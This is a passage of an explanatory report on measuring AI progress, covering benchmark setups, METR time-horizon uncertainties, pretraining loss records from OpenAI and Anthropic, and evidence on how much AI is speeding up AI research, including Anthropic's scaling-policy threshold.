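A model's score can depend heavily on the setup, the software that connects the model to the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to it. The choice of setup can also change how models rank. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), which is above Astra's standard score but below its adapted one.

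The standard setup is safer for measuring a trend, because otherwise better software could be mistaken for a better model. The adapted result is more relevant for judging danger, since a laboratory or an attacker can adapt the software too.

A perfect score also gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because the ECI's formula assigns exactly 100% only to infinite ability. Near-perfect scores leave almost as much uncertainty. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well the model performs without writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to saturating the tasks, and its estimated time horizon ranged from 8 minutes to an hour.

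### Why are long time horizons so uncertain?

METR's main estimates have the same weakness for the strongest models. By March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Few of them are hard enough that a strong model often fails, so the estimate for such a model depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

METR calculates the chance of success on a task as *p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With this formula, doing better on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and when Barry changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

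Other reasonable choices matter too. The last row comes from ErnestScribbler and the rest from Barry.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different sample of tasks | Often up or down by a factor of 2 |
| Different curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%; down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30% for frontier models, possibly 0–60% |
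| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models |
| Failed human attempts included | Up 28–47% |

The correction for task lengths is large because human times vary so much. Barry estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length in 80% of cases. When METR staff estimate the length without a successful human attempt, the factor is about 4. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

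Kwa warned readers against trusting small differences. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Higher reliability is even harder to measure. Some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, but estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

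Kwa trusts the slope more than any single estimate, since errors common to all the horizons cancel out. However, several of Barry's corrections mainly affect the newest models. Using only private tasks and correcting for task lengths gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, barely above METR's published figure for Opus 4.5. The apparent doubling within two and a half months could be mostly an artefact, although the same corrections might also lower the figure for Opus 4.5.

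This correction affects the long trend less. The increase from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to 12 hours is about seven and a half doublings, and the correction removes only slightly more than one.

Changing the tasks can also change the slope of the trend. When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. This made the trend steeper, though the new doubling time was still within the old margin of error. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, raised a related worry about the acceleration in 2025. He pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack human completion times, so a consistent error in estimating their length could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

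Forecasts from these trends are much less reliable than the record of past progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to the data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for past models, but their predictions for future models differed widely. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing one assumption about how quickly doubling times shorten can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

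### Would the work be good enough outside the test?

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which is then checked with automated tests. In a real project, the people who maintain the code would also have to accept the change.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), published in March, examined how often project maintainers would accept AI-written code changes that pass the SWE-bench benchmark. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, along with 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR scaled the models' results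 to allow for inconsistent reviewing.

Even with that allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could normally revise the work after comments.

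A constant gap of this kind would not affect the trend. If the score under human review is always 24 points below the test score, the two lines are parallel. For time horizons, the equivalent is a constant ratio. If the horizon on real work is always a quarter of the measured one, it is always two doublings behind. At a doubling time of 105 days, the horizon on real work reaches each level seven months after the measured one and grows just as fast.

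The same reasoning applies to whole fields. Kwa reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings. If those horizons doubled every 105 days, they would reach today's software level in about a year and a half to two years. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels.

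A growing gap would be more serious, because progress on the benchmark would then overstate progress on real work. METR's study found only weak evidence of this. Scores under human review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap was closing.

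To settle this, METR could ask reviewers with fixed standards to judge successive models on the same work, without telling them which model wrote what, and see whether the ratio of real to measured horizons falls. The yearly growth factor for measured horizons is now about 3.4 times what it was on the old trend. If the ratio used to be constant, it would now have to shrink by a factor of 3.4 every year for real work to be improving only at the old pace.

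*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work is large and growing. Naam compared the horizons implied by the models' index scores with records of AI's work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend.

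The size of that gap is a strong reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of a researcher's work. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because it covers only four months at one company and Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from index scores. Staff may also give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve, which would hold down the internal success rate even if the models were getting better at every kind of task.

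## What do the laboratories' pretraining records show?

Laboratories also track progress by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Measuring it requires no tasks, graders or human completion times. Laboratories rarely publish these figures, but OpenAI released them on 22 November 2026 for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. OpenAI's loss fell several times faster in 2026 than in the years before, but the broad capability indices show no change in trend at that time.

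### How log-perplexity works

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity, from these probabilities. The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for each token in the test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities.

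Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, then 25%, then 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the model's loss. The model would have the same loss if it gave every correct token a probability of about 46%. A lower loss is better, and a model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of zero.

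Loss also measures how far a model can compress a text, because predictable tokens take less space to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the post that accompanied OpenAI's figures, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that training a better compressor is the main source of a model's intelligence and that most other techniques only harness it.

Loss doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does, because a model that already guesses the next token correctly can still lower its loss by raising that token's probability from 60% to 70%. Some tokens in a program, such as a closing bracket, are easy to predict. Others depend on what the programmer is trying to do, so a model that understands the program better should predict them better.

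Perplexity still has a floor, because even a perfect predictor could not foresee every arbitrary name a programmer chooses. Nobody knows where that floor is, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among four problems that Pachocki acknowledges.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff who, when discussing that earlier model, already called the internal codebase their best held-out test, so OpenAI probably didn't choose the test to produce a striking chart. Using a fixed sample also rules out a change in the mix of tests as an explanation for the bend in the benchmark indices.

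The table uses the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns convert each loss into the probability that would give the same loss if every correct token received it, and into the average space needed to store a token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
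| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Start of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 | 50% | 1.01 |

The differences look small, but they are averages over every token, including the easy ones. They also show that nobody can predict a model's abilities from its loss. No observer could have inferred from a move from 40% to 47% that models were about to solve famous problems in mathematics.

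Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. By this fit, loss fell about as much in the nine months to November as it would have in five years at the earlier rate. The ratio is rough because only a few of the models came out after the break. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

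### Why a slowdown would have been normal

Researchers have found that loss usually falls with training compute along a predictable curve:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*<sup>α</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *E* is its floor, and *A* and α are constants. *C* is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

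Suppose the gap is 0.40, effective compute grows tenfold every year, and each tenfold increase closes 10% of the gap. Loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. Loss therefore falls by less each year, even though effective compute grows at a steady rate.

By this formula, loss can fall seven times as fast only if effective compute doubles more than seven times as often. If effective compute had been tripling every year before 2026, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. It is hard to believe that growth could continue at that rate. More likely, OpenAI's earlier progress in pretraining was unusually slow, or something about the measurement changed.

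### Could the break be a measurement error?

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI says it has little held-out data.

A small sample makes the absolute level of loss less certain. It affects comparisons between models less, because they all predict the same code and an unusually difficult file raises the loss for every model. Random error is also unlikely to lower the loss of one new model after another. Test code leaking into the training data could do that, but there is no evidence that this happened.

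Mowshowitz is also concerned that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. If it divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 becomes 0.96 because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens, though the model predicts the code equally well. That difference is as large as two years of progress at METR's earlier rate.

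An uncorrected tokenizer change of this size would hide real progress in 2024 and make the first line too flat. Correcting for it could roughly double the earlier slope and so halve the sevenfold ratio. But the change could not produce a steep fall that began in February 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

Ord also objects that OpenAI measured loss on code. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so loss could fall faster on code than on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this. It measured 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using a version of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer. The results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and each predicted a model's ECI score about equally well.

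That makes Ord's objection less likely to explain the whole break, but the study contains no OpenAI models, so a sharp change in OpenAI's training data in early 2026 would not show up in its results. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose, corrected for the tokenizer.

### Was OpenAI releasing a backlog?

An ordinary explanation fits the record better than measurement error does. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, a model code-named Spud arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

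On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then scaled up in several steps using computing power it had previously been unable to use. The timing is plausible, since gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw calls the account "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is certainly true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

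OpenAI's curve looks like what a backlog would produce. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a similar loss to GPT-4.5, so part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI's regular models to a level that GPT-4.5 had already reached.

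The rate in 2026 isn't unprecedented either. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Those models came out between four months and a year apart, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 one counts, so the yearly rate was between 0.08 and 0.24. METR's first line averages that quick fall with the long flat stretch after it. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice METR's earlier rate but less than a third of its later one.

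If the backlog explains the break, the 2026 jump was a one-off spread over several models, and the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the old research and spare compute. So far the fall has continued. By Mowshowitz's reading, an unreleased OpenAI model that METR left out of its fit has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. But the backlog could also explain that further drop.

The next year should help tell the explanations apart. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the rate since February 2026, in a little over a year at the average rate since GPT-4, and in nearly three years at METR's earlier rate.

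Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI simply used more compute. If they lie below it, better methods or data also lowered the loss, and it would then make sense to ask how much of that improvement came from AI.

### Does Anthropic's loss bend too?

A backlog at OpenAI should not affect another company's models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

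Techkoll reports that METR reads the new curve as showing that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared, and a fall of 0.1 on one curve may not be equivalent to a fall of 0.1 on the other.

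Neither an error in OpenAI's code sample nor OpenAI's backlog would explain Anthropic's milder bend. But if AI research as a whole had sped up sevenfold, Anthropic's curve should have bent much more sharply. Together, the two records fit a modest speed-up at both companies, plus substantial catching up at OpenAI. Even the shared speed-up could have an ordinary cause, such as new data centres opening at about the same time.

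### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning (RL), so a loss curve misses the gains from RL. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI, and much of the gain came from RL. The 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the pace of recent reasoning models.

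According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale RL greatly raised capabilities, including on the ECI, but hardly changed the loss. Pachocki also acknowledges that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity. Writing out the steps helps a model solve a problem, but the loss test measures only its immediate predictions of the next token in text written by someone else.

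Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much progress is not reflected in lower loss. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date, using models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. So about half of the progress came with lower loss, and the rest came from other sources, mainly better training after pretraining and more computation when answering. Ivanov warns that the split may be different at the leading companies, which keep their weights private.

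A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak, either. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model could be extremely capable, yet its loss could be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Laboratories haven't had much reason to inflate their losses, but they would if developers agreed to limits on loss, as Pachocki proposes. Later records would then be harder to trust.

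### Why don't the capability indices show the same break?

OpenAI's loss and the public ECI record changed pace at different times:

| Period | OpenAI's loss | Best public ECI scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to September 2024 | Little change | Slow rise |
| September 2024 to January 2026 | Little change, apart from GPT-4.5 | Fast rise |
| From February 2026 | Fast fall | Fast rise at about the same pace |

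The middle row is easy to explain. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months in 2024: companies used more RL, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation on each answer. None of this would lower the loss. The last row is harder to explain, because a better base model should make a better finished model, so a sudden improvement in pretraining should have pushed the ECI above its old trend.

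Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December. Techkoll reports that they noted no matching break in either the ECI or METR's own index, the MCI. They hypothesise that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI, and both indices capture the combined result because they let models use output tokens flexibly.

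Suppose that in 2025 all 14 points of a year's progress on the ECI came from better use of output tokens. If 7 points came from that source in 2026 and 7 from pretraining, the index would continue in a straight line despite the large change in the sources of progress.

This requires one source of progress to weaken just as the other strengthened, which could be a coincidence but also has a plausible explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspects that RL's share of training compute may already be too large to double again. If so, the easy gains from scaling RL may have been running out when OpenAI's pretraining recovered. METR describes its note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and the hypothesis remains untested.

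The companies' separate ECI trends fit the idea that the acceleration had two sources, which arrived at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale RL that OpenAI got a year earlier.

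A real acceleration in 2026 also might not show up in either the ECI or the MCI. dprkay suggests that these indices may tend to produce straight lines, because researchers design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and developers train models in response to the benchmarks.

A fixed set of tests that allows models little or no written reasoning could distinguish between these accounts. If METR's hypothesis is right and better use of output tokens is hiding the break, these tests should show OpenAI's models improving much faster from February 2026. They should also show much less progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than the ordinary indices do.

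## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Benchmarks and loss curves show how fast models improve but little about why. Finding the cause requires looking inside an AI lab, as METR did at Anthropic between August and October 2026. On 5 November, it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup.

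### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), however, notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had limited access to internal systems and unreleased models.

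The main measurement that METR could publish uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's graph shows the newer trend at about 29 points a year, close to the 28.8 that Anthropic calculated in April when it assumed the trend changed at Opus 4.5. Anthropic had very few models to go on in April, so it matters that the faster rate has continued for another half year.

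METR could also include unreleased models, and their results rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single step up after which the old pace resumed. Mowshowitz writes that one could still argue this from public models alone. A jump combined with a smaller change of pace remains possible. When dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times after allowing researchers ten weeks to start benefiting from an early version of Mythos Preview. Both fits show acceleration, though less than METR's, and dprkay warns that the error bars on the scores are very wide.

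METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and METR offers two possible reasons why this is lower than the Anthropic-only figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.4 the more accurate estimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the Anthropic-only figure the better guide. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" allows for both explanations, since METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Like the benchmarks, that judgement covers only well-specified tasks with clear answers.

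METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with much less confidence, that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has sped up AI progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the low end of METR's range and 2.4 for the high end, without accounting for uncertainty about the 80% used as the exponent.

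All of these figures are higher than most specialists expected. Even with its most aggressive settings, the group's forecasting model had estimated less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times AI-driven speed-up by November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The public evidence is too limited to say whether these forecasters underestimated how useful the models were or METR's estimate is too high.

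### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

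Outsiders can examine and refit the AECI graph, as dprkay did, but they cannot check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks too. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the report's most important claims.

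The surviving quotations show that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes and the other put it in the top two. A third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic removed the words that would identify it, so readers can't judge how strong an alternative it is.

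Publishing all the evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. METR's judgment still deserves considerable weight, because it is an outside body with no fee at stake and it saw far more than anyone else who has published on the question. But its 80% figure is an expert guess, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the reasoning behind it.

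### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic had a reason to care whether the number was above or below 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the set of safety rules that the company writes for itself, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

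1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research caused this, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

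METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November Anthropic had moved closer to that view. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

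Cotra's reading is reasonable, but it depends on which baseline is used and how much of the speedup must come from AI. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI was helping much. A fast stretch within those months would raise the threshold. If AI was already helping much in 2025, the baseline would have to come from an earlier period, when progress may have been slower, and the threshold would be lower. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, 1.7 is not enough, but the second condition, as Cotra describes it, requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI.

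Nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's August statement matched its central estimate, but the company gave the public a firm answer to a question it was privately close to undecided about. An early-warning threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare, so when progress toward it is this hard to measure, preparations need to start well before the central estimate reaches it.

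### The rival explanation: reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist explains Anthropic's acceleration without AI doing any research: large-scale RL simply reached Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough to help much. nostalgebraist asks why a similar change at Anthropic should need a different cause.

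If RL had doubled the pace of the whole industry and AI researchers had then doubled it again, the record would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist sees no sign of that, and finds instead that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so it caught up and took the lead once both had.

METR also thinks something other than AI helped start the acceleration, so its account is closer to this one than the headlines suggest. The disagreement is about what has sustained the acceleration through 2026. If RL or hiring started it and AI assistance then took over, the original cause must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, or the trend line would have become even steeper. dprkay thinks the line may have steepened, with progress running at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and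 reaching double the old pace only recently. The scores are too noisy to distinguish a gradual speedup from a single change of slope.

RL could still be an explanation even if total training compute grew no faster than usual, because a company can shift compute from pretraining to RL. METR had records of the compute used for each kind of training, so it may well have checked for such a shift, but the redactions hide whether this influenced its estimate.

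The timing doesn't fit nostalgebraist's RL explanation well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's break. If RL caused the break, Anthropic must have scaled it up long after first using it. That is possible, since early versions of a method often use little compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that RL accounts for part of the recent speed-up but argues that this is no reason to be less concerned. If researchers got more progress than expected from the same effort, AI progress has become easier to make, and future AI researchers will benefit from that too.

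The two explanations predict different things:

| Evidence | If RL explains the pace | If AI researchers explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on RL | Rises sharply shortly before late 2025 | Need not change at that time |
| Anthropic's pace in 2027 | Slows as RL becomes too expensive to scale up further | Stays high or rises |
| OpenAI's pace | No second acceleration | Accelerates again as its agents improve |
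| Teams that work without agents | Keep up with the others | Fall well behind |

Only the third row can be checked with public data so far. OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index rose by roughly 17 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and by roughly 22 points a year from then to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That looks like the start of a second acceleration, which would count against nostalgebraist's view. But each rate is based on just two models whose scores could be off by several points, and OpenAI's recovery in pretraining could explain the faster rise without any help from agents.

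Anthropic could settle the question in the first row now by publishing how its RL compute grew, even if it gave only relative figures. Settling the last row would require a lab to randomly assign some research projects to people working without agents. Labs are unlikely to slow their own staff for long, but a few weeks of this on small projects would reveal more about the cause than another year of benchmark scores.

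### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do the work that researchers give them. It published a first account, *Research acceleration*, over the Labor Day weekend in September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI wrote that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When the account came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules.

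In a follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

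These are real tasks from a working laboratory, so they are better evidence about AI research than most benchmarks. A 46% success rate puts the agents' 50% time horizon on this work at a few hours at most, whereas the horizons measured on METR's test suite were already above 16 hours in the spring. The success rate also depends on which tasks the researchers hand over. They may be giving agents harder work than in March, but they may also have learned to pick tasks that agents can do, which would raise the rate.

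To estimate how much time an agent saves if it fails more than half the time, suppose a task takes a person three hours, and writing the instructions and checking the agent's work takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all types, March) | 3 h 4 min | None |
| 46% (all types, October) | 2 h 22 min | 1.3 times |
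| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1 h 23 min | 2.2 times |

With these made-up times, delegation would have wasted a little of the researcher's time in March and saved about a fifth of it in October. So steady improvement in agents can change their usefulness rather suddenly. The calculation leaves out some benefits. A researcher can run many agents at once, and a failed attempt may contain something worth keeping.

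Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's November data as evidence against METR's conclusion. Use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900% since July, and code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so Grendel1209 would expect a clear effect at OpenAI too if AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic.

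This is a good argument against reading eight times the code as eight times the research, but a weaker one against a doubling of progress. Experiments need chips, which agents don't create, so the number of experiments could stay flat even if AI was helping a lab a great deal. The benefit would have to come from choosing better experiments, making fewer mistakes and learning more from the results. OpenAI's figures don't show whether any of that happened. More useful figures would be the number of experiments, weighted by the compute they used, and the share that led to a change in the next model.

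### Do people know how much AI helps them?

The largest figures come from asking staff. In a survey at Anthropic around the release of Mythos Preview, staff estimated a gain of about four times, and Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of about twelve times with the latest internal models.

Such answers are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it, and suggested dropping such surveys if the company didn't find them meaningful. In its February risk report, Anthropic had used an earlier survey to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) criticised that survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that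 the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research itself.

People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work may be unreliable. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed AI tools on about half of them. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Reviewing and correcting the tools' output took more time than the developers noticed.

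The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it included the new data in a February progress report (METR, 2026). Developers from the original trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. The method had also become less reliable, because many developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them unaided. AI presumably helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR believed that AI was helping more than it had a year earlier but could not say by how much.

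### From more code to faster progress

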